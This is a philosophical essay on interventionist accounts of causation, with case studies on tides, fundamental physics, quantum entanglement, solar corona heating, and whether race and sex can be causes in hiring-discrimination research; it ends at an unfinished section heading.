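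But people can settle a disagreement without finding that anyone was wrong. If one person says the station is "here" and another says it is "there", a map can show that both are right. Similarly, we and the time-reversed agents might agree on the events and how they are correlated, and note which way each group faces in time. Price could accept this kind of settlement, so the fact that there is only one reality doesn't refute him.

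Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, distinguishes three ways in which concepts can depend on their users. One is pragmatic dependence. If causal concepts depend on us in this way, facts about more fundamental physical structures determine whether a causal belief is true, and our practical needs explain why those structures interest us. "Foreigner" depends on us more directly, because we can't tell whether "he is a foreigner" is true without knowing who is speaking. If "cause" depends on us only pragmatically, Price's comparison of "cause" with "foreigner" makes causation look less objective than it is. DeWitt, a realist about causation, argues that Ismael's perspectivalism is consistent with realism. Ismael has since moved closer to realism about causal structure. In an abstract on her page *Causation, Laws of Nature, Metaphysics*, she writes that even people who take physics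 as fundamental should recognise causal structure as "more basic than global laws".

Agents can also differ in ways unrelated to time. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, points out that before we can find a causal relation, we have to choose how much detail to include in our description. Geologists describe a fault in terms of stress and friction, and leave out the positions of individual atoms. Evans argues that the level of detail that suits us depends on our bodies and senses, and on the instruments we design to fit them. Creatures who share these limits form a class and will tend to agree. Evans applies the same reasoning to quantum mechanics, which he thinks may be a peculiarly human theory, though he admits this is speculative.

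For the earthquake, at least, this dependence seems compatible with realism. Creatures the size of a molecule might have no use for the idea of friction, and so might never say that it caused anything. But if we explained the idea to them and they ran the seismologists' experiments, they should get the same results we do. Evans himself says that the physical system contributes to what agents can do with it, and he calls this contribution "infrastructure", a term he borrows from Weinberger and colleagues.

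Other realists reject any connection between causation and agents. Michael Tooley (2026), in *Causation: A Defense of a Non-Reductionist Approach*, argues against analysing causation in terms of laws, counterfactuals, probabilities, conserved quantities or agency. He devotes a chapter to Gasking, Menzies and Price, and Woodward. His main objection to Menzies and Price is that their analysis is viciously circular, and he supports this objection with a philosophical and a neurological argument.

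Tooley's main objection to Woodward concerns truthmakers, the facts that make statements true. Philosophers usually develop this kind of objection as follows. Suppose the earthquake wouldn't have happened if something had reduced the friction. Something about the actual plates must make this true, and the obvious candidate is that friction was causing the strain that led to the earthquake. In that case, causation explains what would happen under an intervention, so we can't use the intervention to explain causation.

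Tooley treats causation as a theoretical relation, which we know about through its role in a theory, much as physicists know about electrons. According to *Yafeng Shan, Alternative Approaches to Causation*, a review of a collection Tooley contributed to, he starts from statements about causes and probabilities that he considers largely uncontroversial, then defines causation as the one relation that makes them all true. On this view, the earthquake needs no special treatment. In an early draft of his book's first chapter, Tooley gives the example of pollen grains moving erratically in a liquid because invisible molecules hit them. People can have good evidence for this without manipulating the molecules.

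In the same draft, Tooley compares causation with colour, but for a very different purpose from Menzies and Price. He thinks children believe redness is a quality on the surface of a tomato, and that physics gives us good reason to think no such quality is there. Adults kept the word "red" but changed its meaning to a power to produce certain experiences. Tooley considers whether our natural beliefs about causes might be false in the same way, since causes have a direction and the laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future. Menzies and Price used colour to reassure people that a concept can depend on us and still be true of the world. But if Tooley is right about children, "red" became true of tomatoes only after its meaning changed.

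Price argues that if causation were an irreducible relation of the kind Tooley describes, nobody could have good reason to believe in it. Tooley replies that physicists have good reason to believe in mass, charge and quarks, and that he doesn't see why causation should be different. But he also explains that, for a non-reductionist, two possible worlds could match in every non-causal fact and still differ in what causes what. There could therefore be a world in which the same plates ground together, the same city shook and every laboratory model slipped in the same way, but friction did not cause the earthquake, and no experiment could show that we don't live in that world.

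Tooley can say that the evidence still makes it much more likely that friction was the cause, because his definition connects causes with probabilities. Scientists often accept a theory without being able to rule out every alternative. Menzies and Price don't need this argument, because the supervenience principle behind their reasoning from models excludes such a world. But they need a reason to accept that principle, and a seismologist's success with her models isn't one, because the models would behave the same way in both worlds.

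## The Moon and the tides: changes that physics rules out

People can't move the Moon any more than they can move a continental plate. This isn't usually a problem for interventionists, because they count any suitable outside process as an intervention, whether or not a person carries it out. But Woodward concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that there may be no suitable process for the Moon. Anything that moved it might also disturb the tides directly, and then it wouldn't be an intervention. If causes have to be things that a real intervention could change, the Moon's gravity doesn't cause the tides, which hardly anyone would accept.

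### How to move the Moon

The Moon raises tides because it pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. For a Moon of mass M at distance d and an Earth of radius r, the difference between the pull on the near side and the pull on the centre is about 2GMr/d³, where G is the gravitational constant. This difference, the tidal force, weakens with the cube of the distance, while the pull weakens with the square.

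At the Moon's present distance, the tidal force on each kilogram of water is about 1.1 millionths of a newton. If the Moon were twice as far away, the force would be 2³ = 8 times weaker, or about 0.14 millionths. The Sun adds another 0.5 millionths, which wouldn't change. When the Sun and Moon line up, their combined force would fall from about 1.6 to 0.64 millionths, and the Sun would become the main cause of the tides.

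Now suppose that a stray planet as heavy as the Earth passes by and drags the Moon outwards. The planet has 81 times the Moon's mass, so even at more than four times the Moon's present distance, it would raise tides as large as the Moon's are now. Anyone measuring the sea then would see the combined effect of the planet and the Moon's new position. The planet fails Woodward's second condition, M2, because it affects the tides directly as well as by moving the Moon. The researcher's pill failed the same condition when patients improved because of their expectations.

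The planet might leave again, but by then it would probably have shifted the Earth's orbit too, changing the Sun's effect on the tides. Rockets on the Moon's surface would disturb the tides less, but they would still have some direct effect, since anything that can push the Moon has mass or energy and so exerts some gravitational pull on the sea.

How much this matters depends on how strictly we read M2. The coin used in a drug trial also exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the patients, and nobody thinks this spoils the trial. If we ignore effects that small, a gentle enough push on the Moon might count as an intervention, and Woodward says only that there "may well be" no process that qualifies. But whether the Moon causes the tides surely doesn't depend on how much a rocket pushing the Moon would also affect the tides directly.

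### Two ways out

One solution is to drop the requirement that a physical process move the Moon. Using Pearl's method, we set the Moon's distance to twice its present value, leave every other equation unchanged and calculate a tidal force one-eighth as strong. Woodward calls this a setting intervention. It involves no planet or rocket that could itself pull on the sea.

Woodward himself still requires interventions to be possible, but they need not be physically possible. He calls such interventions possibility-constrained. On his account, X causes Y only if Y would change under an intervention on X and that intervention is possible in some stated sense. In his view, it is enough that a well-grounded theory coherently describes the change and lets us work out what would follow. Newton's theory does this for a Moon that moves outwards while nothing else disturbs the sea, even if no real process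 could produce exactly that change. Woodward admits that this notion of possibility could be clearer.

Both solutions use the same calculation and give the same answer about the Moon. Woodward adds that a setting intervention on the Moon's attraction needn't specify whether the Moon's mass or its distance changes. That is true if we only want to know whether the attraction is a cause, but to calculate the size of its effect, we have to specify which one changes. Halving the Moon's mass halves both the attraction and the tidal force. Moving the Moon about 1.41 times as far away also halves the attraction, but it cuts the tidal force to 35% of its present value.

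The two kinds of intervention give different answers when a law connects two quantities but nobody can make sense of changing one of them separately. Under the setting reading, such laws tend to count as causal. Woodward sees this as a reason to keep some requirement that interventions be possible, because many philosophers of physics, and some physicists, doubt that every physical law describes causes and effects.

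### The universe and its next state

On the setting reading, the state of the whole universe at noon causes its state a second later, if the laws determine how the universe develops. But nothing outside the universe could change its state at noon, and even Pearl thought that in this case "causality disappears because interventions disappear". He observed that scientists normally study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background. In his view, this choice allows them to talk about outside interventions and about a direction from cause to effect.

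Woodward and others have used Pearl's remark to defend part of Russell's view that physicists have no use for causes. They argue that fundamental physics contains no causes because it describes the universe as a whole, which nothing outside can disturb. Causal claims do make sense in medicine and geology, they say, because those fields study open systems, which outside influences can disturb. In *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, Reutlinger calls this the open systems argument and rejects it.

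Reutlinger questions whether interventions on a closed universe are impossible. He takes Woodward to require only that interventions be logically possible. We can describe a universe of particles that obey Newton's laws, with nothing outside it, and a second universe with the same history until noon, when an extra particle appears and knocks one of the others off course. Newton's laws then determine what follows. A defender of the argument could reply that this would be a different universe, not a changed version of the first. Reutlinger answers that it only has to be similar enough for us to work out what would have happened, and he doubts that many interventionists want to rely on claims about what is essential to a universe.

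He thinks the possibility of intervening isn't enough to give causation its direction in time, so he doesn't conclude that a closed universe contains causes. A universe with a single particle illustrates the problem. The particle starts at 0 metres and moves at 2 metres per second, so ten seconds later it is at 20 metres. If we set its starting speed to 3 metres per second instead, it reaches 30 metres. But Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If we set its later state to 30 metres and 3 metres per second, we can calculate that it must have started at 0 metres with a speed of 3 metres per second. By the same test, then, the later state seems to cause the earlier one.

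Interventionists can prevent this by requiring that interventions affect only what comes later. But Reutlinger points out that the direction of causation is part of what the argument was supposed to explain. He also objects that an open system is one that outside causes can influence, so the argument assumes that there are causes. Woodward doesn't mind using causal terms in a definition, but the objection is more serious here because he was trying to explain how there can be causes in medicine if there are none in fundamental physics.

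Reutlinger is more sympathetic to an explanation from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave. Its defenders, who include David Albert and Barry Loewer, accept that the basic laws have no direction in time. They assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (a highly ordered one), and that every microscopic arrangement compatible with that state was equally probable. These assumptions explain why coffee cools and doesn't heat itself up. Albert and Loewer think the same assumptions explain why the future depends on what happens now in a way that the past doesn't. Reutlinger doubts that interventionists can adopt this explanation without revising some of their views about what causal claims mean.

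The philosopher Myrvold questions whether physicists study closed systems at all. He thinks the universe as a single object of study is a fiction, quite unlike scientific practice. Even when a laboratory insulates a system almost perfectly, the physicist's model includes only a tiny fraction of what happens inside that system. The rest affects the part being modelled, so the model in effect describes an open system. If Myrvold is right, the puzzle about the universe's next state gives us little reason to doubt the causal claims that physicists actually make.

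### Matter and the geometry of spacetime

The field equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, relate the stress-energy tensor to the metric. The stress-energy tensor describes the matter, energy and pressure at each point. The metric describes the geometry of space and time, including distances and how fast clocks run. With suitable initial and boundary conditions, a physicist can put in different values for the stress-energy tensor and calculate the metric. On the setting reading, matter therefore causes the geometry.

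Woodward doubts that the field equations describe a causal relationship, because nobody can specify the stress-energy tensor without referring to the metric. For a simple fluid, and with the speed of light set to 1, the tensor is

T = (ρ + p)uu + pg

where ρ is the fluid's density, p its pressure, u its velocity through spacetime and g the metric itself. Even density is an amount of energy per unit of volume, and volume depends on the metric. An intervention has to affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, but in this case specifying the supposed cause already involves specifying the outcome. Woodward suggests that the metric depends on the stress-energy tensor by law without being its effect.

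General relativity also complicates the case of the Moon. The field equations imply that energy and momentum are conserved at every point, so they have no solution in which the Moon jumps to a wider orbit with nothing pushing it. They do have solutions in which the Moon was always further away and the tides were lower, and interventionists could compare one of those with the actual world. They could instead use Newton's theory, as Woodward does, since it is accurate enough for tides. But then whether an intervention is "possible" depends partly on which theory we use to describe it.

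### Entangled particles

Suppose a source sends out two entangled particles with a total spin of zero, one to Geneva and the other to Sydney. When an experimenter measures either particle's spin along some axis, she gets "up" half the time and "down" half the time. If the experimenters in both cities choose the same axis, they always get opposite results.

It seems that if the result in Geneva had been "down" instead of "up", the result in Sydney would have been "up". Woodward reports that this connection arguably counts as causal on many standard theories of causation, including regularity theories and Lewis's. It also seems to count as causal on the setting reading, because we can write an equation that makes Sydney's result the opposite of Geneva's, and when we change Geneva's result in the equation, Sydney's changes too.

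But the experimenter in Geneva can't use this connection to affect anything in Sydney. She can choose whether to measure her particle, and along which axis, but not which result she gets, and her colleague gets "up" half the time whatever she does. She could use a magnet to force her particle's spin to be "up", but that would destroy the entanglement and leave the chance of "down" in Sydney at 0.5. So although the result in Sydney is certain to be "down" when she observes "up", forcing her particle's spin to be "up" doesn't change the chance of "down" there, just as turning a barometer's needle to "low" doesn't change the chance of a storm.

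Physicists have proved "no-signalling" theorems, which are commonly taken to show that nobody could control one result by intervening on the other. Woodward concludes that an account of causation that requires interventions to be possible can deny that either result causes the other. Most physicists agree that neither does, although philosophers are divided.

Woodward may not be entitled to this answer. He accepted the Moon as a cause even though a clean change to its position might be physically impossible, but here he relies on a physical impossibility to rule out causation. He could reply that Newton's theory determines what would happen if the Moon moved cleanly outwards, whereas standard quantum mechanics doesn't determine what would happen if an experimenter could choose the result of her measurement. Nothing the theory does allow her to do changes the chances in Sydney. The distinction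 seems fair, but it depends on the version of the theory. In David Bohm's version, what happens to one particle can instantly affect the other, so someone who accepts it might reasonably say that there is a causal connection that nobody can exploit.

### Would a miracle do instead?

If an intervention doesn't have to be physically possible, it hardly seems to differ from one of Lewis's miracles. Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, argues that we don't need merely logically possible interventions to explain what causal claims mean. He thinks interventionism is inadequate whether or not we keep them, because keeping them makes us evaluate the counterfactuals wrongly and dropping them turns interventionism into a version of the counterfactual theory. Marcellesi, in *Interventionism*, also blames the theory's problems on the kind of possibility it requires, and sees no easy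 way to fix them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Reutlinger would replace the intervention with a miracle that changes the supposed cause, and ask what follows. This works well for the Moon because a miracle has no mass, so it can move the Moon without itself pulling on the sea.

Glynn makes a similar proposal in *Of Miracles and Interventions* because he hopes to define causation without causal terms, which Woodward thinks is impossible. Woodward had argued that Lewis's rules sometimes lead to the wrong miracle. Suppose that low pressure sets a thousand barometers to "low" and also guarantees a storm. The storm would still have come if none of the barometers had read "low". But changing the needles one by one would take a thousand small miracles, which add up to a big one, while a single small miracle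 could have kept the pressure high. Under Lewis's rules, we should suppose that the single miracle happened. The rules therefore imply that there would have been no storm without the "low" readings, and that the barometers together caused it.

Woodward avoids this result because a change in pressure is not an intervention on the barometers with respect to the storm. Glynn argues that we can avoid it without mentioning interventions, by stipulating a separate small miracle for each needle at the moment of the reading, even if Lewis's rules would favour something else.

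Miracles can also have side effects. Woodward describes a driver who is late for an appointment because she is in the left-hand lane and can't reach an exit on the right. If her car had miraculously jumped to the right lane, other drivers might have swerved in alarm and blocked the exit, making her late anyway. To deal with this, Glynn adds further miracles that hold fixed actual facts, such as the fact that nobody swerved. On his analysis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first when some set of actual events or absences between them is held fixed.

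In reply, Woodward doubts that anyone could tell where to put the miracles without causal information. This objection seems weak against Glynn, whose rule specifies when each miracle happens. Woodward also argues that miracles and interventions lead to different causal judgments, and the universe's next state appears to be an example. Moving one particle at noon would change the exact state of the universe then, and so its state a second later. On Glynn's analysis, the first state therefore seems to be a cause of the second. His analysis also gives causation a direction, but only because he stipulates that the past stays the same until the miracle happens, which he admits rules out backwards causation in principle.

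Anyone who thinks the state of the universe at noon does cause what comes next will see Glynn's verdict as an advantage. So the case for keeping interventions is strongest for those who already share Woodward's doubts about causes in fundamental physics.

### Evidence about things nobody can move

Mathias Frisch thinks those doubts go too far. In *Causal Reasoning in Physics* (2014), which Woodward discusses, he argues that physicists use causal ideas extensively, at least in classical theories such as electromagnetism, and that interventionism captures these ideas well. For example, the equations of electromagnetism allow radio waves to converge on an antenna from all sides or spread out from it. But an engineer predicting what a transmitter will do considers only the waves that spread out, and treats the current in the antenna as something she can change from outside. Woodward thinks Frisch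 and the sceptics could both be right, if causal ideas suit many physical theories but not all.

Physicists can also use changes that happen naturally. The Moon's orbit isn't a perfect circle, so its distance from Earth varies each month between roughly 363,000 and 405,000 kilometres. By the inverse-cube rule, the tidal force should be almost 40% stronger when the Moon is at its nearest than at its farthest, and people can check this against the tides without moving the Moon.

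The Sun's corona, or outer atmosphere, is harder to study. Its temperature is at least a million degrees, about 200 times that of the layer below, and physicists don't know exactly why. One theory is that movements at the Sun's surface twist and braid its magnetic field lines, which then release energy in bursts as they reconnect. The other is that waves travel up the field lines and release their energy in the corona.

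Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, describe two ways of investigating what heats the Sun's corona. In one study, researchers compared the brightness of the hottest loops, which indicates temperature, with the amount of magnetic flux in 48 magnetically active regions. Regions with more flux tended to be brighter, as did regions where flux was emerging or cancelling out. These correlations don't establish that reconnection heats the corona, because some regions without complex magnetic structures are also hot, at one to three million degrees, and some with complex structures are cooler.

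The other way was to build a mathematical model. One equation gives the acceleration of the hot gas from pressure, gravity, magnetic force and friction, and another describes how the moving gas changes the magnetic field. Researchers used a simplified version of such equations to simulate turbulent waves in a loop of the corona, and compared some of the results with observations of the Sun. In such a model they can make setting interventions, changing the density or the field strength to see what happens to the heating. The comparison with the Sun gives some reason to trust what the model implies about these interventions.

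Asgari-Targhi and colleagues distinguish causes as difference-makers, which researchers usually study with statistics, from causes as parts of a mechanism, which they often study with models like this one. They think scientists rely too heavily on statistics. Their medical example is the Seven Countries Study, in which the nutritionist Ancel Keys and his team collected data on 12,763 middle-aged men from 1958 to 1964. Keys found that deaths from heart disease were correlated with eating saturated fat, and governments issued dietary advice based on his work. A later analysis of the same data found a closer correlation with sugar. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues argue that Keys should have asked how fat could damage the heart.

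Knowing the mechanism would have helped, but both studies also had the simpler problem that a correlation across countries, or across regions of the Sun, doesn't show what would happen under an intervention. A strong magnetic field might be a confounder, both complicating a region's structure and carrying more powerful waves. So an interventionist, who also thinks of causes as difference-makers, would have been just as unwilling to conclude that reconnection heats the corona.

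Medical researchers can sometimes settle such a question with a randomised trial, even if they don't know how a treatment works. Solar physicists can't run one, so they depend more on models of the mechanism. But a model in which waves heat the corona shows only that waves could heat it, and reconnection might still supply much of the heat. The wave models also predict variations in the corona that present instruments can't detect, but physicists hope to look for them with future NASA instruments.

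## Sex and race in hiring: can a fixed attribute be a cause?

We can use Newton's theory to work out how strong the tides would be if the Moon were twice as far away, even if nothing could move it there without side effects. It is harder to say what would have happened to a woman who was turned down for a job if she had been a man, because it isn't clear what else about her we should change. As a man, she might have gone to a different school, studied a different subject or never applied. Some statisticians conclude that a person's sex and race can't be causes of anything. But the claim that an employer rejected a woman because of her sex seems to be causal, and laws against discrimination rely on such claims.

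### No causation without manipulation

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, recalls that he and the statistician Donald Rubin made up the motto "no causation without manipulation". *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of the work of three economists, traces it to Rubin in 1975. Holland counts as a cause anything that could "in principle" be a treatment in an experiment, even if the experiment would be too expensive or too cruel to carry out. This requirement is weaker than Collingwood's similar-sounding view that a cause is something people can change now.

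Suppose a fourth-grader, u, can take either a new arithmetic course, t, or the standard one, c. If her test scores after the two courses would be Yₜ(u) and Y꜀(u), the effect of the new course on her is the difference between these potential outcomes:

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Statisticians can't observe both of a child's possible scores, so they compare averages across many children. But there is a difference to estimate only if both scores are possible, so the child must be one who could have taken either course.

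Holland thought that sex and race fail this test, and called them attributes. In his view, an attribute can change only if the unit changes so much that it is no longer the same unit. No child has both a score as a girl and a score as a boy, so we can't subtract one from the other. If girls average 65 on an exam and boys average 60, he would let us say that girls did five points better, but not that being a girl raised anyone's score by five points.

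The subtraction doesn't prove this by itself, since no child takes both arithmetic courses either. The argument also depends on the claim that a child who took the new course could have taken the standard one, whereas a girl could not have been a boy.

Holland compared three explanations of why a woman did well on an exam. The first is that her teacher coached her, which we can easily compare with what would have happened without coaching. The second is that she is a woman, which Holland took to mean only that women did better than men. He was unsure about the third, that she studied. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that would be imposed on her, like coaching, rather than her own choice. An agency theorist would find this case the easiest of the three, because a free agent can study as a means to passing.

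Even smoking was once a disputed case. In 1957, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smokers might differ genetically from other people in ways that explained their higher rate of lung cancer. Smoking would then have been a sign of a genetic attribute. One of Fisher's critics replied that people who smoked more had higher rates of cancer, and that people who stopped had lower rates than those who didn't. Holland reads this reply as an attempt to show that smoking is something people can do more or less of, and so can be a cause.

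### Ravens, kittens and embryos

A change can be impractical and still make sense. Nobody can move the Moon, but we know what it would be for the Moon to be further away. We can also imagine altering a raven's genes so that its feathers grow white. But suppose someone says that being a raven causes a bird to be black, and asks us to test this by considering what the same animal would have been like as a kitten. Replacing the raven with a kitten wouldn't be a change to the raven, and nothing in the request settles what should stay the same. A possibility-constrained intervention must at least be coherently describable, and this one isn't. Interventionists who accept that requirement can reject the claim about ravens without rejecting causal claims about the Moon, and they can still say that certain genes make the feathers black.

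Holland in effect puts race and sex with the raven. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, sets out the argument about race in steps:

1. A person's race is a necessary property, one she could not have lacked.
2. So a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. So no statement of the form "if she had been of another race, she would have earned more" is true. (Philosophers often count statements with an impossible "if" clause as trivially true, but that doesn't help here.)
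4. So the effect of race on an individual is undefined.
5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.
6. So race is not a cause.

The philosopher Clark Glymour disputed Holland's restriction in a comment published with the 1986 article. In 2014, he and Madelyn Glymour published the commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. *Gender disparities in rehospitalisations after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2024) describes the position that race and sex can be causes even if we can't break them into parts that people can manipulate, because causal claims can rest on systematic dependence without hypothetical interventions. If so, Holland's rule is a guide to which effects statisticians can measure in experiments, not to which things are causes.

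Marcellesi argues against two of the steps. Against step 5, he uses one of Holland's examples. Holland found it difficult to see how a child's achievement in primary school could be a treatment in an experiment, and concluded that it can't cause her choice of secondary school. But schools often choose pupils by their results, so achievement surely affects where a child goes. Marcellesi concludes that some causes don't fit Holland's framework.

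Marcellesi also sees no good reason to believe step 1. Holland inferred that race is a necessary property from the claim that no experiment could assign it. But something can be possible even if no experiment would bring it about. Marcellesi suggests replacing the motto with "no causation without counterfactual states".

He then describes an experiment that could assign race. Thirty days after conception, scientists alter embryos' genes at random and move the embryos at random between mothers. This would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it breaks no law of nature, and Holland had said that practical and ethical obstacles don't matter. Marcellesi notes that the experiment wouldn't work if race depends on who a person's biological parents are.

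The embryo experiment is a good reply to Holland, but it is not much use for studying discrimination. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, considers a candidate who was turned down for a job last week. She isn't asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race, since she might then never have applied. Weinberger also thinks the debate about whether she would be the same person is a distraction. If we could change her race and leave her other properties alone, we could learn what we want to know from the comparison, even if the result counted as a different person. He thinks the real difficulty is that we may not be able to vary race independently of everything else.

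*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the dispute over whether sex and race can be causes "something of a storm in a teacup". It argues that it would be very strange to deny that they are causes in the general sense philosophers discuss. Researchers need more care when they say that a particular group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean.

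### What "being female causes lower pay" could mean

Even if sex can be a cause, a claim that it causes something may be ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, Woodward discusses the claim that being female causes a person to face discrimination in hiring or salary. This might mean that a woman's pay would rise if she changed sex and kept her qualifications, that her pay would rise if her employer believed she was a man, or that the gap between men and women would shrink if changes in law and custom ended various biased practices. Holland preferred the last reading, while Woodward thinks all three are legitimate.

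The readings can give different answers. Suppose a company pays $30,000 a year plus $2,000 for each year of training, and takes off $1,500 if the manager believes the employee is a woman. On average, men have five years of training and women have four, because the local college prefers to admit men.

| What changes | Women's average pay | Gap with men |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $36,500 | $3,500 |
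| Managers believe the women are men | $38,000 | $2,000 |
| The college treats women and men alike | $38,500 | $1,500 |
| The college and the managers both treat them alike | $40,000 | $0 |

In this company, being a woman lowers pay by $1,500 if we count only the effect of the manager's beliefs, and by $3,500 if we count all the biased practices. A woman who changed sex after her training would gain $1,500, but only if her manager came to believe she was a man.

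Guido Imbens, an economist who has worked closely with Rubin, thinks researchers should always say which change they have in mind. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), he considers the sentence "she did not get the position because she is a woman" and finds it unclear until someone specifies an intervention. One possible intervention is to hide the candidate's sex from the people who choose. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied orchestras that did this by having musicians audition behind a curtain. Imbens rejects Pearl's view that the do-operator applies equally well to things nobody can manipulate. He quotes with approval the statistician David Cox, who thought that gender is not a causal variable "in most situations", which allows for exceptions that Holland's rule does not.

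### The résumé experiments

To test for discrimination in hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Weinberger explains that they took candidate names from birth certificates and then surveyed people about which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because respondents didn't think of these as Black names, although more Black parents chose them.

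Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so a white name raised the callback rate by about 50%. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that a better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names.

In a much larger experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest employers in the United States. The employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants with white names, and 2.1 percentage points fewer of those with Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others women.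 An average effect of zero can therefore hide discrimination in both directions, much as the birth control pill's two effects on blood clots might cancel out.

Assigning names at random is an intervention on the name with respect to callbacks, and nobody doubts that the names made the difference. It is less obvious what this shows about race, since the applicants don't exist and so have no race to change. Employers may also infer other things from a name, such as how rich the applicant's parents are. If they do, changing the name tests for more than racial discrimination, just as giving someone a pill tests for more than the effect of the drug.

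### Changing what the employer believes

James Greiner and Rubin say that the experimenters changed the employer's perception of race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), they propose treating perception as the cause in studies of discrimination generally, and apply this approach to research on race and the death penalty. Perceived race satisfies Holland's rule, because an employer who believes an applicant is Black could have believed she was white. Greiner considers actual race a poorly defined concept in some situations.

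The proposal also sets when the treatment starts. In *Timing Is Everything*, a post that predates the paper, Greiner suggests the moment when the decision maker first perceives the applicant's race. If the treatment started at birth, the applicant's education would be partly a result of it, and a researcher who compared only applicants with the same education would remove part of the effect she wanted to measure. If it starts when the employer opens the envelope, the applicant's education comes earlier, and the researcher can safely hold it fixed. In the invented company, she would measure the $1,500 and leave out the effect that comes through college.

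Marcellesi objects to this account by imagining a society with two races, A and B, whose only employer pays As 30% less than equally qualified Bs because he believes their work is worth less. The natural explanation is that an A earns less because she is an A, but Greiner and Rubin have to say that she earns less because the employer perceives her as an A. Marcellesi asks why we shouldn't also say that people earn more because of their perceived experience rather than their experience. This objection seems weak, because perceptions of experience matter too, and an applicant who lies convincingly about hers may well get the job.

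Marcellesi's other objections are harder to answer. One is that when there are many employers, it isn't clear whose perception matters. Another is that something must cause the employer to perceive an applicant as an A. If race can't be a cause, that cause must be something correlated with race, such as skin colour. But some As may have a different skin colour from most As, and the employer would then treat them as Bs. He thinks this would be discrimination by skin colour rather than race.

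Weinberger adds that the employer's perception of race can't simply replace race in a causal graph. Suppose race affects hiring both through the applicant's qualifications and through the employer's reaction to her race. His perception explains his reaction but not her qualifications, which she had before he knew of her.

### Bundles and signals

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), treat race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately, rather than as a single thing. These elements include skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, diet, religion and wealth. Nobody can change all of them, but an experimenter can change some, such as a name. Researchers can also compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element.

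This fits the idea that society, not biology, makes race what it is. But as Weinberger points out, it doesn't explain why the experimenters chose the names they did. If names are just part of the bundle, it isn't clear why changing Greg to Jamal tests for racial discrimination but changing Greg to Brad doesn't. The choice makes sense only because employers take "Jamal" as a sign that the applicant is Black.

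Weinberger therefore calls the change of name a signal manipulation. He distinguishes a category C (race), a signal S that reliably tracks it (the name) and an outcome Y (a callback). The experimenter leaves C as it is and changes S from the value it would have for one race to the value it would have for another. If Y changes, she has found an effect of C that operates through S.

If someone turns a barometer's needle to "low", a sailor who doesn't know this may stay in port because she takes the needle as a sign of low pressure. We could therefore test whether low pressure keeps sailors in port through its effect on their barometers, without changing the pressure. Similarly, the name on an invented résumé doesn't indicate any real person's race, but it affects the employer because names usually do indicate race.

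Sometimes a researcher can use a change in whether decision-makers can see a person's race. In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial mix of drivers whom police stopped by day and by night, assuming that police can't see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of those stopped by day, that is evidence that police take race into account.

Weinberger thinks race can be more than its signals even if it is a social construct, and compares it with the authenticity of a painting. Buyers value an original far above a perfect copy, which is a fact about society. We can't turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to the price, but we can tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see what they offer. They still care whether the painting is authentic, not what someone has told them. On this view, an employer who rejects a white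 applicant because he mistakenly thinks she is Black has not, strictly speaking, discriminated against her because of her race. Weinberger admits that this is controversial, and here Greiner and Rubin's account seems closer to what most people would say.

Weinberger's method works best when a signal is easy to isolate. In 2017, academics staged a play in which actors of the opposite sex repeated Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures from a presidential debate. Many audience members disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. It is unclear whether this suggests that voters hadn't held Clinton's sex against her, because people judge a smile differently in a man and a woman. Perhaps the male actor should have smiled less, but once we adjust behaviour in this way, it is hard to know where to stop. Weinberger concludes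 that it makes sense to ask about the effect of race or sex in some settings, such as résumé screening, but not in others.

### Changing something else

According to Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson argued in 2014 that because nobody intervenes on race itself, researchers should instead ask about interventions on things people can change, such as education or income. *Gender disparities in rehospitalisations after coronary artery bypass grafting* explains that this means estimating how much of a disparity would remain after such an intervention. In the invented company, giving women as much training as men would leave $1,500 of the $3,500 gap. A government could act on this figure without deciding whether sex is a cause.

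The remaining $1,500 might come from discrimination by managers or from something the researchers didn't measure, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. VanderWeele and Robinson also allowed that race itself could be interpreted as a cause, if "race" stands for a combination of physical, social and cultural characteristics.

Suk and Lyu use a similar idea to find out why exam questions favour one group. In 1987, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a maths question about basketball on the SAT, a test for admission to American colleges. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have answered if she had been exposed to sport as much as boys typically are, rather than if she had been a boy. Their question is more useful to a test designer, who can rewrite the problem so that it isn't about basketball.

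### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

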